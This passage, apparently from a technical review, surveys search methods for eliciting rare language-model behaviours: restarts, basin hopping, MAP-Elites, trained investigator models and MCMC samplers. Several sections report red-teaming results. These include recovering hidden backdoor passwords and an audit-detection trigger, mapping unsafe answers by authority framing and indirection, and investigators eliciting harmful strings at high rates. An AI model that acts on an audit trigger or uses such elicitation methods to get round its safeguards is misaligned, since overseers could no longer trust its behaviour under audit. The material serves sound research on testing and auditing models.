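The gap between the gradient-based searches and GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance. The differences among the three versions of EPO are much less certain. The 95% interval for the win rate over EPO is about 50% to 70% for EPO-Inpainting and 47% to 66% for EPO-Assist. The limit of 9 is also generous. It is almost five standard deviations above ordinary text, if Thompson and colleagues' figures for short extracts apply to these models.

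Some searches found inputs unlike any in the dataset examples. One latent seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. A search for distinct regions is meant to make this kind of discovery, but the benchmark scores methods by activation and fluency and doesn't count how many different kinds of input they find.

GPT-4o, which had access to the target word, did best on the stories, and its edits beat EPO's in 87.5% of cases. In eight of a sample of 20 stories, EPO took the shortcut of inserting the target word. Only one of the 20 relied on a second meaning of a word, as with "rash" and shingles, so a searcher who inspected a handful of results could easily have missed that kind of solution.

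Graham and colleagues also tested EPO on hidden triggers, using models they had trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password was present. EPO recovered a one-token password in about 5% of cases and never recovered one of two or three tokens. Their explanation is that the score gives no signal until the whole password is in place. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token passwords, and if all the pairs near the correct one score the same, EPO has nothing to guide its search.

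They then changed the score for a model whose trigger was any sign that it was under audit. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to detect the trigger and had EPO maximise the classifier's output. The resulting prompts produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Training the classifier required examples of the trigger, so this method can't discover an unknown one. But the result shows that a better score can make a region much easier to reach.

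### What a fluency penalty costs

Fluency penalties seem to lower the score rather than help a search escape small peaks. Cardoso and colleagues added penalties of four strengths to GCG to test whether they would smooth out the peaks that trap it, but stronger penalties led to lower activations. Three people rated prompts for 60 latents, and a moderate penalty didn't make the prompts noticeably better at revealing what the latent responds to. GCG's prompts were often informative despite being garbled, if their activation was high.

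Melamed and colleagues got a similar result with evil twins. Penalising improbable text gave them more fluent prompts that matched the original less closely, and restricting the search to common English tokens didn't improve the match either.

### The arithmetic of restarts

Suppose a basin of attraction has share b, meaning that a random start has probability b of ending at its peak. The chance that n independent starts all miss it is

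(1 − b)ⁿ.

In the toy landscape of two hills, B's basin covers a fraction b = 5% of the square. Twenty starts all miss it with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For at least a 95% chance of finding it, the number of starts n must satisfy (1 − b)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, or 59 starts. For small basins, the number needed is roughly 3/b.

| Basin share | Chance that 20 starts miss it | Starts for a 95% chance of finding it |
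|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Finding every region takes more starts than finding any particular one. If 20 hills each have a basin share of 5%, 59 starts give a 95% chance of finding any given hill but only about a one-in-three chance of finding all 20. Raising the latter to 95% takes about 117 starts. In practice the shares are unknown, so a stopping rule has to estimate them from the peaks already found.

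A restart's chance of finding a region depends on the size of its basin, which can be a much worse guide to the region's probability than it was for hills A and B. We can add to the toy landscape a flat-topped hill C with almost vertical sides. Its top, which lies above the threshold, has area 0.01, and its whole basin has area 0.011, taken from A's. C is ten times as probable as B under the reference distribution, but only about one start in 91 ends on C, compared with one in 20 for B. A set of 20 starts misses C 80% of the time.

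Climbing can also take more evaluations than random sampling. If a region has probability p and basin share b, and each climb takes c evaluations of the score, restarts need c/b evaluations on average to hit it, while random draws need 1/p. Climbing therefore needs fewer evaluations only when c is less than b/p. For hill B, b/p is 0.05/0.001 = 50, so a climb of 100 evaluations would do worse than random sampling. Local optimisers are most useful for rare behaviours. For a region with the same basin share but a probability of one in a billion, climbing would need fewer evaluations than random sampling even if each climb took 10 million.

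### Restarts in prompt space

A token search makes random choices, so one starting prompt can lead to different peaks. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two prompts on 50 mostly difficult latents. The median gap between the best and worst of the three runs was 0.20, on a scale where the strongest dataset example scores 1. The formula still works if b is the probability that a fresh start and the random choices after it lead to the region. Basins then have no sharp boundaries, and even repeating a climb from the same prompt may find something new.

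The distribution of starting prompts also affects b. In the same experiment, a prompt written by a language model led to higher activations than a string of random tokens in 62% of comparisons. This is only weak evidence about fluent starts in general, because the experiment used one prompt of each kind, and these were chosen because they had done best and worst in an earlier test.

The formula also requires the starts to be independent. Every 30 rounds, EPO performs a restart, which discards all its prompts except one and rebuilds the population from that survivor. This can free a search whose prompts have become near-copies of each other, but every later prompt descends from the same one, so ten restarts are not ten independent starts. Graham and colleagues report that EPO often gets stuck despite these restarts. The 60 runs on the "example" neuron were independent, so they had a 4.6% chance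 of missing a basin with a 5% share and a 55% chance of missing one with a 1% share.

Independent climbs also do well against a shared population when the search budget is limited. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on six separate prompts and EPO on a shared population of six, and GCG reached the higher activation on 63% of 486 latents. They attribute this partly to EPO's shared selection, which quickly fills the population with variations on one prompt. The comparison favours GCG, because it ignores fluency, which EPO partly optimises for. Graham and colleagues, who counted only fluent texts, had found EPO far ahead of GCG. Cardoso and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, starts from prompts built out of the model's own likely continuations and keeps three groups of prompts separate. It beat GCG on 70% of the latents.

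### Basin hopping

Basin hopping is a compromise between one long climb and many fresh starts. Chemists developed it to find the lowest-energy arrangements of clusters of atoms. In a search for high scores, it works like this:

1. Climb to a peak.
2. Make a random change much larger than a normal step.
3. Climb again from there.
4. Move to the new peak if it is higher. If it is lower by an amount D, move there with probability exp(−D/T), and otherwise return to the old peak.
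5. Repeat from step 2.

In the toy landscape, A's summit is 10 and B's is 8. At T = 1, a search on A that lands in B's basin moves to B with probability exp(−2), or about 14%. A move from B to A is always accepted. The depth of the valley doesn't affect either probability, because the rule compares only the summits. To find every region, a searcher should record each peak above the threshold, including those that step 4 rejects.

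The main setting in basin hopping is the size of the random change. If the change is too small, the next climb returns to the same peak, and if it is very large, the method becomes ordinary restarting. Intermediate changes work best where good peaks lie near each other, because the search then spends less time in poor regions. This can also keep the search within one group of peaks, so that it never reaches a distant group. The restart formula doesn't apply because successive climbs aren't independent.

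In both EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting, a language model changes many tokens at once, and the gradient search then climbs from the new text. Because the language model writes fluent text, these jumps favour fluent regions.

### How rugged are prompt landscapes?

The right size for a jump depends on how quickly the score changes from one prompt to another. Two recent studies measured this for prompts containing task instructions, using the model's accuracy on the task as the score. Both used a separate model to turn each whole prompt into a vector, and measured the distance between prompts as one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

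Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, asked Llama 3.2 to spot errors in statements using two sets of prompts. The first set had 1,024 prompts, which filled one template with every combination of ten error types. The second had 1,000 prompts, generated by an algorithm that favoured unusual wording. Hintze then measured how the correlation between two prompts' accuracies varied with the distance between them. In the template set, the correlation fell smoothly with distance, as it would if accuracy changed gradually between neighbouring prompts. In the second set, it was low for near neighbours, highest at a distance of about 0.3, and lower again beyond that.

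Hintze then simulated random walks from the 50 worst prompts in each set, limiting each step to a maximum distance and recording the best accuracy each walk reached. In the template set, steps of up to 0.063 were enough to raise the average best accuracy from 0.46 to 0.61. In the varied set, the average stayed near 0.09 until the limit reached 0.4 to 0.5, then jumped to about 0.54.

Hintze interprets the low values as walks trapped on local peaks, but at least part of the result has a simpler explanation. The walks could visit only prompts in the set, and no two prompts in the varied set were closer than 0.102, so a walk with a smaller step limit couldn't move at all. A real search could generate prompts between the existing ones, and some of the new prompts might form a path upwards.

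Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used the semivariogram, a measure from geology. For each distance d, it is half the average squared difference in accuracy between pairs of prompts about that far apart. They then fitted a curve in which the correlation between two prompts' accuracies falls as exp(−d/a). The range, a, is large for a smooth landscape and small for a rugged one.

| Task | Prompts | Range a | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
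|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.18 |
| Multi-step tasks in apps | 58 | 0.180 | 0.19 |
| Labelling financial terms | 96 | 0.663 | 0.64 |

Accuracy on the labelling task stays correlated over nearly four times the distance. Zhu and colleagues describe the range as the distance at which accuracy becomes effectively uncorrelated, but their formula still gives a correlation of 37% there. They chose the semivariogram because ordinary correlations can mislead when prompts form clusters with different average accuracies. The same problem may affect Hintze's varied set, whose accuracies had several separate peaks.

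The ranges come from fewer than 100 prompts per task, all of which an optimiser had kept among its best, so they describe the area around successful searches better than the space as a whole. Neither study counted peaks or measured their basins, and both scored average accuracy on a task, which may vary more gradually than the score for a rare behaviour. The measurements are most useful for choosing the size of a jump. On the formula-writing task, a new prompt at a distance of 0.05 from the old one would probably perform much like it, with a fitted correlation of 75%, whereas at a distance of 0.5 the correlation would be only 6%.

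## How can a search be steered away from regions it has already found?

Independent restarts make no use of earlier results. In the toy landscape, 19 climbs in 20 end on hill A, however often the searcher has already found it. A search wastes fewer evaluations if its earlier finds influence where it looks next. It can penalise inputs that resemble those finds, keep an archive with separate places for different kinds of input, or train a language model to propose prompts unlike those it has already proposed.

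### Penalties on similarity

Let sim(x, y) be a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs and is close to 0 for very different ones. Having found x₁, …, x_k, the searcher now looks for the input that maximises

s(x) − λ · (highest value of sim(x, x_j) over the earlier finds),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another option is to optimise a whole batch of inputs together and subtract a penalty for each similar pair.

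Suppose a search has found the summit of hill A, which scores 10, and the summit of hill B scores 8. With λ = 1, A's summit drops to 9 and still beats B. With λ = 3, it drops to 7 and B wins. But a point on A's slope with a score of 9 and a similarity of 0.3 to A's summit gets 9 − 3 × 0.3 = 8.1, which also beats B, so the search returns a second point from the region it had already found. A similarity measure that falls off more slowly with distance would penalise all of hill A, but it would also penalise B if B is close by.

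Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem early. To see what a neuron responds to, they start from a random image and use gradient ascent on the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues found that different random starts usually led to the same final image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, got round this by starting each climb from a different kind of image. For a neuron that stands for one class, such as "bell pepper", their method works like this:

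1. Run the roughly 1,300 training images of that class through the network and record 4,096 activations from a late layer for each.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers, and then to a point on a flat map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Start one climb from each average image.

The images for the "grocery store" neuron showed rows of produce, a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. Those for the "bow tie" neuron showed ties on a white background, on people and on cats. Some of the grocery images looked so much like fruit that the classifier was more confident in the label "fig" or "custard apple" than in "grocery store". The researchers chose the number ten, as with PRISM's five clusters, so it is not a finding about the neuron.

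Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, say that this approach had limited success, and use a penalty instead. At a given layer, the network computes a response r_i(p) for each filter i at each position p in the image. Their method summarises an image by its Gram matrix G, which has the entries

G_ij = Σ_p r_i(p) · r_j(p).

An entry is large if filters i and j respond strongly in the same places. The researchers optimise several images at once and add a diversity term to the activation:

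C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b),

where a and b run over the images and cos is the cosine similarity of two Gram matrices, each written out as one long list of numbers.

Without this term, the image for one neuron had eyes and downward curves, as if the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. With it, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron mostly responds to the texture of fur. Existing photographs, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture, supported this. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

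Olah and colleagues acknowledge that pushing images to differ can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and can separate images in unnatural ways. For a neuron that responds to balls, the search produced a variety of balls but didn't cleanly separate footballs from tennis balls. They think dataset-based methods divide the kinds more naturally, but may be less useful for predicting what a network does with other data.

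Adding up similarities can also hide duplicates. If each of the three pairs in a batch of three images has a similarity of 0.4, the total is 1.2. A batch with two identical images and one very different one can have similarities of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to the same total. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, avoid this by rewarding the smallest distance between any two images in the batch. They maximise

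Σ_i y(x_i) + α · Σ_i log P(x_i) + λ · min d(x_i, x_j),

where y is the neuron's activation, P is the probability of the image under a model of natural images, and d is the distance between the activations that two images produce in the previous layer. For each neuron, they used the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum.

In one layer of the classifier VGG-19, this made the smallest distance 2 to 100 times larger than it was with climbs from random starts. The largest increases probably come from neurons for which two of the random-start climbs had ended at almost the same image, making the original distance close to zero. Even a twofold increase shows that random restarts alone had understated the variety.

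However, the varied images may not come from separate regions. Some neurons responded to a texture wherever it appeared in the image. Cadena and colleagues could build one large image for each of these neurons, from which a crop at any position activated the neuron strongly. Sliding the crop across the large image links pictures that look quite different through crops that all activate the neuron strongly, so the pictures probably belong to one region. The pixel-by-pixel average of two such pictures activated the neuron much less, which is another case where activation drops along the straight line between two inputs but stays high along a curved path.

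### Archives

With a penalty, the searcher has to decide how much score to give up for variety. An archive avoids this choice by making each input compete only with others of its kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the best-known algorithm of this type, MAP-Elites:

1. Choose one or more descriptors, which are measurable features of a candidate, and divide their ranges into cells.
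2. Generate random candidates, compute the score and descriptors of each, and put it in the matching cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep only the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant, or combine two occupants.
4. Compute the new candidate's score and descriptors. Store it if its cell is empty or if it beats the occupant.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

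In robot design, the score might be speed and the descriptors height and weight. The result is a map of the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight.

Step 4 lets the search cross barriers. Suppose hill A lies in the west of the toy landscape and B in the east, and the archive divides the square into ten strips from west to east. A hill climber on A never steps down into the valley. MAP-Elites keeps the best point it has found in each strip of the valley, however low, and can start later steps from there. Mouret and Clune saw something similar when they evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns. They traced the ancestors of four of these networks and found that the lines of descent often ran through distant parts of the archive.

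In that experiment, MAP-Elites filled more cells than random sampling, an ordinary evolutionary algorithm or a method that rewards novelty. It also found better networks overall, even though the ordinary algorithm looked only for the best one. Mouret and Clune call their paper a preliminary draft and say the data may change.

The result depends heavily on how the strips are drawn. If they ran the other way and both summits lay in the same strip, the archive would keep A's 10 and discard B's 8. If hill A covered three strips, it would fill three cells. The number of cells above the threshold can therefore be higher or lower than the number of regions. Saving every candidate above the threshold, as well as each cell's winner, at least keeps B from being discarded.

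An empty cell is also ambiguous. Mouret and Clune explain that a cell may be empty because no candidate has those descriptors or because the search failed to produce one.

### A map of unsafe answers

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) applied MAP-Elites to unsafe behaviour in language models. Their behaviour score, Alignment Deviation, runs from 0 to 1. Two other language models judge each answer in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score becomes its Alignment Deviation. The descriptors are how indirectly a prompt makes its request (query indirection) and how much authority it claims (authority framing). A language model rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on both. They divide each scale into 25 steps, which gives an archive of 625 cells.

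The search began with 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 iterations on each of three models. Half of the mutations moved a prompt along one of the two descriptors, and most of the others reworded or combined prompts. Munshi and colleagues gave the same number of queries to random sampling, GCG, PAIR (in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt) and TAP (which does this along several branches). Each table entry gives the share of cells filled, then the number of cells above the threshold of 0.5.

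| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63%; 370 | 36%; 146 | 72%; 0 |
| PAIR | 61%; 291 | 63%; 73 | 59%; 0 |
| TAP | 42%; 255 | 26%; 68 | 30%; 0 |
| GCG | 7%; 173 | 35%; 0 | – |
| Random | 5%; 30 | 1%; 3 | 9%; 0 |

The paper calls the share of filled cells "behavioral coverage", but a cell counts as filled even if its prompt led to a safe answer. GPT-5-Mini has the largest share of filled cells, but none are above the threshold. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled many more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many above the threshold. The figure of 173 cells above the threshold for GCG on Llama-3-8B can't be right, because GCG filled only 7.2% of the 625 cells, which is 45.

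The comparison favours MAP-Elites because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fill the grid that the paper uses to score them all. Small differences in these counts may also be due to chance. In a smaller experiment, with three runs of 3,000 queries on each of five other models, the number of cells above the threshold averaged 146 for Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 77. The count varied much less for Claude Haiku 4.5, averaging 95 with a standard deviation of less than 2.

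### Are the filled cells separate regions?

Munshi and colleagues argue that unsafe prompts form "behavioral attraction basins". They define a basin as a contiguous area of the map with values above 0.5, and describe Llama-3-8B as having a single massive one. Elsewhere they count each cell above 0.5 as a basin, which gives 370 for the same model. Neither definition matches the meaning of "basin of attraction" in optimisation.

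The count of 370 depends on both the grid and the score. Doubling the number of steps on both scales would split those cells into as many as 1,480, without any change in the model. With a general toxicity score in place of Alignment Deviation, MAP-Elites filled almost as much of the map for Llama-3-8B (62%) but found only 288 cells above the threshold.

The single large basin is also unreliable as a count of regions. The paper measures continuity in the descriptors or in sentence embeddings, not in token edits. Two neighbouring cells might contain prompts about fraud and about self-harm with similar ratings, but the similarity doesn't show that any chain of token edits connects them above the threshold. A single cell can also hide several regions, because it keeps only the prompt with the highest score in any of the ten categories.

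Noise could add some cells that don't belong on the map. With 15,000 iterations and 625 cells, the search tests an average of 24 candidates per cell and keeps the one with the highest score. If each candidate had only a 3% chance of giving an answer above the threshold, at least one of 24 would do so 52% of the time. Sampling several new answers from each cell's winner would show how many of these scores were due to luck.

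The maps also show horizontal bands, where the score changes abruptly at certain levels of authority framing. Munshi and colleagues interpret the bands as thresholds at which a model recognises authority, but the rating scale might also produce them. Each row is 0.04 wide, so a rater that answered only in multiples of 0.05 would put no candidates in the rows starting at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76. Rows that receive few candidates would tend to have lower maximum scores regardless of the model's behaviour. On Llama-3-8B, the narrow low-scoring bands lie at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, fairly close to three of the rows that such a rater would miss.

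The filled cells are bins that the experimenters chose, and the study doesn't establish how many separate regions they cover. The maps still allow a broad comparison between models. The same search found unsafe answers almost everywhere it looked on Llama-3-8B, in patches on GPT-OSS-20B and nowhere on GPT-5-Mini.

Munshi and colleagues accept that two descriptors lose information and that the real structure probably has more dimensions. They say that the method extends to more descriptors, which is true, but the number of cells rises quickly. A third descriptor with 25 steps would give 15,625 cells, more than the budget of 15,000 iterations. Ten descriptors with 25 steps each would give about 95 trillion cells.

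### Training a model to propose prompts

The methods so far start from scratch for each behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* moves most of the work into training. The result is an investigator, a language model that receives a target output y and writes a prompt x meant to produce it. Training aims to maximise

E[log P(y | x)] + β₁ · E[−log Q(x | y)] − β₂ · E[−log P(x)],

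where P gives probabilities under the model being studied, Q gives probabilities under the investigator, and E is an average over targets and the investigator's prompts. The first term rewards prompts that make the target output likely. The second is the investigator's entropy, which is high if it spreads its probability over many prompts. The third is a fluency penalty like EPO's.

If β₁ and β₂ both equal 1, the best possible investigator samples from P(x | y), the distribution of prompts given that the target output followed. The main experiment used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1, for which the best investigator would write prompts in proportion to P(y | x)^1.67 · P(x)^0.17. This favours prompts that reliably elicit the target output and gives fluency much less weight, so how often a strategy appears among the investigator's prompts is a poor guide to the probability of a region.

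Training has three stages. In the first, the researchers gave the studied model, Llama-3.1 8B, a million short extracts of web text and recorded its continuations, because getting an output from a prompt is much easier than finding a prompt for a given output. They then trained a copy of the model, the investigator, to write the extract when shown the continuation. This supervised training taught the investigator to write about the right subject, but its prompts didn't reliably produce the target.

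The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The investigator writes several prompts for a target text, and the better prompt in each pair is the one that makes that text more likely. DPO made the prompts more effective but often narrowed them to one strategy, such as including the target text in the prompt so the model would repeat it.

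The third stage repeats the second with a penalty on earlier finds. Each new round starts again from the supervised investigator and uses the reward

log P(y | x) − λ · log Q_old(x | y),

where λ = β₁ − β₂ and Q_old is the average of the investigators from all earlier rounds. Suppose that λ = 0.5 and that Q_old gives a repetitive prompt a probability of 1 in 10 and an unfamiliar one a probability of 1 in 1,000. If their values of log P(y | x) are −1 and −2, their rewards are

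- repetitive prompt: −1 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 0.15
- unfamiliar prompt: −2 + 0.5 × 6.91 = 1.45

The unfamiliar prompt scores higher, even though the target is 2.7 times less likely to follow it. This stage is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 optimisation method, and builds a mixture of investigators by repeatedly adding the one that most improves the objective. The penalty comes from the entropy term, because a mixture gains more entropy from prompts it currently gives a low probability.

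The researchers tested four rounds on 4,096 harmless continuations of web text. In this table, log-probabilities closer to zero are better.

| Investigator | Average log-probability of target | With the best prompt sampled | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Round 2 | −1.41 | −1.07 | 2.58 |
| Round 3 | −1.26 | −0.89 | 1.66 |
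| Round 4 | −1.02 | −0.60 | 1.09 |
| All four rounds | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

In round 1, the investigator mostly found repetition. In round 2 it found prompts that open with a list of facts, and in round 3 it found passages that lead naturally into the target. Round 2's prompts were less effective than round 1's, as expected when the reward discourages the easiest strategy. By round 4, the prompts were almost as effective as round 1's and still more varied.

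The entropy of 1.43 for all four rounds is exactly the average of the four separate values, so it can't show whether the rounds differ. If they do, the entropy of the mixture is higher than 1.43. A separate measurement of how much the prompts repeat the target is better evidence that the rounds differ, because different rounds covered different ranges.

Later rounds also stayed effective on outputs that a model should refuse to give. The researchers counted a success if the best of 25 prompts worked. Each of the four rounds succeeded on at least 95% of 574 harmful strings. On 50 harmful requests, round 1 succeeded on 98% and the later rounds on 80% to 88%. In both tests, the combined entropy was far higher than the entropy of any single round, but these figures are hard to interpret. The entropy of an equal mixture of four distributions can exceed their average entropy by at most log 4, which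 is 1.39 nats or 2 bits. For the harmful strings, the combined figure of 3.42 exceeds the average of 0.73 by 2.69, so it can't be the ordinary entropy of an equal mixture.

In a third test, the investigators tried to make the model endorse common misconceptions. Twenty-five prompts from the combined investigator succeeded on 85% of the targets, and 75 prompts from three rounds succeeded on 93%. The researchers take the increase as a sign that different strategies suit different targets. They may be right, but tripling the attempts from a single round would probably also have raised the success rate.

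Continuing to nine rounds on the web text brought little improvement after about the fourth. There may have been few strategies left to find, or the penalty may have stopped leading to new ones.

The penalty can fail if an earlier investigator is too narrow. The final DPO model sometimes had such low entropy that it was useless for steering later rounds, likely because it gave high probability to only a few exact wordings, so a slight rewording of the same strategy escaped the penalty. The researchers instead used the investigator from the second of 15 DPO iterations, which tended to use a similar strategy with more variety.

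### Differences that the search can't express

Such a search finds only differences that its distance measure or descriptors can capture. The Gram matrix adds up responses over all positions, so it is nearly the same for a ball on the left of an image and a ball on the right. A penalty based on it therefore does almost nothing to push the search towards finding both. The distance that Cadena and colleagues use depends on position, which helped them discover that some neurons respond to a texture wherever it lies, but it would also count many shifted copies of one pattern as different.

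Similarly, in the story about the healthcare plan, an archive whose descriptors were the length and politeness of the edit could put an edit about a hasty politician and one about shingles in the same cell, and would then discard the lower-scoring one. Adding a descriptor for topic would keep both, but the searcher would first have to suspect that topic mattered.

Mouret and Clune present the choice of descriptors as an advantage because it lets users create variety in the features they care about. This suits a robot designer who wants a fast robot of every height, but it works less well for someone looking for unknown ways to trigger a behaviour. Mouret and Clune acknowledge this limit, saying that the archive is diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space".

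A searcher can reduce the problem by comparing the inputs found on a measure the search didn't use, as the investigator researchers did with repetition. If an archive sorted by politeness and length also varies in topic or in the model's activations, the search has found more variety than its descriptors required. If it doesn't, the searcher can repeat the search with the new measure as a descriptor.

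*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to break its character specification. A written category can express far more kinds of difference than a grid with two scales. But the search still has to generate the right category, and it would probably miss groups of inputs with no short description, such as the garbled evil twins.

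## How does Markov chain Monte Carlo move between regions, and why does it get stuck?

An archive or an investigator can return varied inputs, but the frequency of each kind is a poor guide to its probability. In the long run, a sampler returns each kind in proportion to its probability. A common way to build one is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which makes a long chain of small random changes to an input, accepting or rejecting each one according to the target distribution. A chain that ran forever would visit every region, but a real one may spend its whole run in the first region it enters.

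### The target distribution

The usual target is the reweighted reference distribution that Wu and Hilton use:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T) / Z.

Here T is the temperature and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two inputs are equally probable under p and score 10 and 8, the first is 7.4 times as probable as the second under q at T = 1, 1.2 times as probable at T = 10, and about 22,000 times as probable at T = 0.2.

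Computing Z for 20-token inputs would mean adding up about 10⁹⁴ terms. MCMC avoids this because it uses only the ratio of two inputs' probabilities, in which Z cancels.

*BayesPrompt* (2026) applies the idea to prompts that lead a model to a given answer. If the score is the log-probability of the answer and T = 1, then q(x) is proportional to p(x) · P(answer | x). By Bayes' theorem, q(x) is then the probability of the prompt given the answer. An investigator trained with β₁ = β₂ = 1 has the same target distribution.

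### Deriving the acceptance rule

Imagine a huge crowd of walkers spread over the inputs in the proportions given by q. Their distribution stays the same if, for every pair of inputs x and y, as many walkers move from x to y as from y to x. Let k(y | x) be the probability that a chain at x proposes a move to y, and a(x→y) the probability that it accepts the move. The condition is then

q(x) · k(y | x) · a(x→y) = q(y) · k(x | y) · a(y→x).

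The two acceptance probabilities must therefore have the ratio

r = a(x→y) / a(y→x) = [q(y) · k(x | y)] / [q(x) · k(y | x)].

Neither can exceed 1, and low values waste proposals, so the Metropolis–Hastings rule sets the larger one to 1:

a(x→y) = min(1, r).

In an invented example, the behaviour is continuing a prompt with "dog", the reference distribution is a language model, and T = 1. The current prompt is "The vet examined the small". One step goes as follows:

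1. The chain picks a position at random, here the last one.
2. It draws a replacement uniformly from the vocabulary, here "barking". The reverse swap would be just as likely, so the two values of k cancel.
3. The swap raises the score from 1 to 2, but the language model gives "barking" only a tenth of the probability of "small". This makes r = 0.1 × exp(2 − 1) = 0.27.
4. The chain moves to the new prompt with probability 0.27. Otherwise it stays, and the old prompt counts once more.

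For the reverse swap, r = 10 × exp(−1) = 3.7, so a chain at "barking" always accepts "small".

Most tokens drawn uniformly would make the sentence nonsensical, and the chain would reject nearly all of them. It can instead draw the replacement from the language model, which proposes "barking" a tenth as often as "small", so k(x | y)/k(y | x) = 10 and r = 2.7. The chain now always accepts "barking", but proposes it less often than other plausible words. *BayesPrompt* draws its replacements from two models, one given the tokens before the chosen position and the other given the answer and the tokens after that position.

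Some methods use the rule without the correction for k and p. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), a language model rewrites training tasks, and the acceptance probability depends only on the change in score. The paper gives the missing factor as π₀(x′)K(x | x′) / π₀(x)K(x′ | x) in its notation. Without it, the result depends partly on which rewrites the language model tends to produce. The chain may still be useful for search, but the share of time it spends in a region does not estimate the region's probability.

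### Proposals that use the gradient

On continuous inputs such as soft prompts, a chain can use Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with added noise. *Regularized Langevin Dynamics for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) gives the update as

x_new = x + (α/2) · ∇log q(x) + √α · ζ,

where ζ is fresh random noise with a variance of 1 and α controls the step size. For the single peak used earlier to illustrate gradient ascent, s(x) = 8 − (x − 3)², take a flat reference distribution and T = 1. At x = 1 the slope is 4, so with α = 0.1 the chain moves to 1.2 on average, give or take 0.32. Gradient ascent would settle at x = 3, whereas the Langevin chain keeps wandering around it. The variance of its positions is 0.526, while the target's is 0.5. The Metropolis–Hastings rule removes this small error, which comes from taking steps of finite length.

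There is a similar proposal for tokens. At each position, the probability of replacing token a with token b is proportional to

exp(½ g · (e_b − e_a) − |e_b − e_a|² / 2α),

where g is now the gradient of log q with respect to the embedding at that position. The first term is half of the estimate that GCG uses to shortlist tokens, and the second favours tokens with nearby embeddings. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022) introduced this proposal, which can change every position at once. An earlier method, Gibbs-With-Gradients, from *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021), uses the gradient in a similar way but changes one position per step.

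The factor of ½ helps the chain accept swaps that raise log q. If a swap raises log q by 4, the estimate is exact and the distance term is negligible, the forward swap gets a weight of e² and the reverse swap a weight of e⁻². The ratio of the reverse weight to the forward weight is e⁻⁴, which cancels the gain of e⁴ in q, so r is close to 1. Without the ½, r would be about e⁻⁴, or 2%, and the chain would reject most of its best proposals.

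Unlike GCG's shortlist, this proposal gives every token some probability. The chain can therefore, in principle, reach regions accessible only through undervalued tokens, but it may take a very long time to propose those tokens.

### What it takes to cross a valley

The gradient doesn't help a chain leave a peak, because it points back uphill. *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (2025) describes getting trapped in local modes as a key limitation of gradient-based samplers.

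A small calculation shows how bad this can be. Let the target be an equal mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5. Each contributes exp(−5²/2) = 0.0000037 of its peak height at the midpoint, so the density there is 0.0000075 of the peak. Now restrict the chain to whole numbers and let it propose a step of 1 to the left or right with equal probability. On the way down from 5, it accepts each step with these probabilities:

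| Proposed step | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 61% |
| 4 to 3 | 22% |
| 3 to 2 | 8.2% |
| 2 to 1 | 3.0% |
| 1 to 0 | 2.2% |

The product of these probabilities is 0.0000075, the relative density at the midpoint. At every point on the way down, half the proposals lead back uphill, and the chain always accepts those. It needs about 1.4 million steps on average to get from 5 to −5. If the peaks were at −10 and 10, it would need about 2.6 × 10²² steps.

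Moving between regions usually gets harder as the number of dimensions, d, increases. Łatuszyński and colleagues explain that a random-walk chain must shorten its steps in proportion to 1/√d to keep its acceptance rate up. In many problems, the probability near the bottom of the valley between regions also shrinks exponentially with d, and the crossing time grows exponentially. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) warns of a similar problem with token sequences, and starts its chain on short sequences that it extends block by block.

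A chain can get stuck even within a single region. Two large areas above the threshold may be joined by a passage so narrow that it contains almost none of the probability. They count as one region because a path connects them, but a chain that changes direction at random will rarely find the passage. The paths that Fawzi and colleagues built between images therefore do not show that a chain would travel between those images in a reasonable time.

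### Parallel tempering

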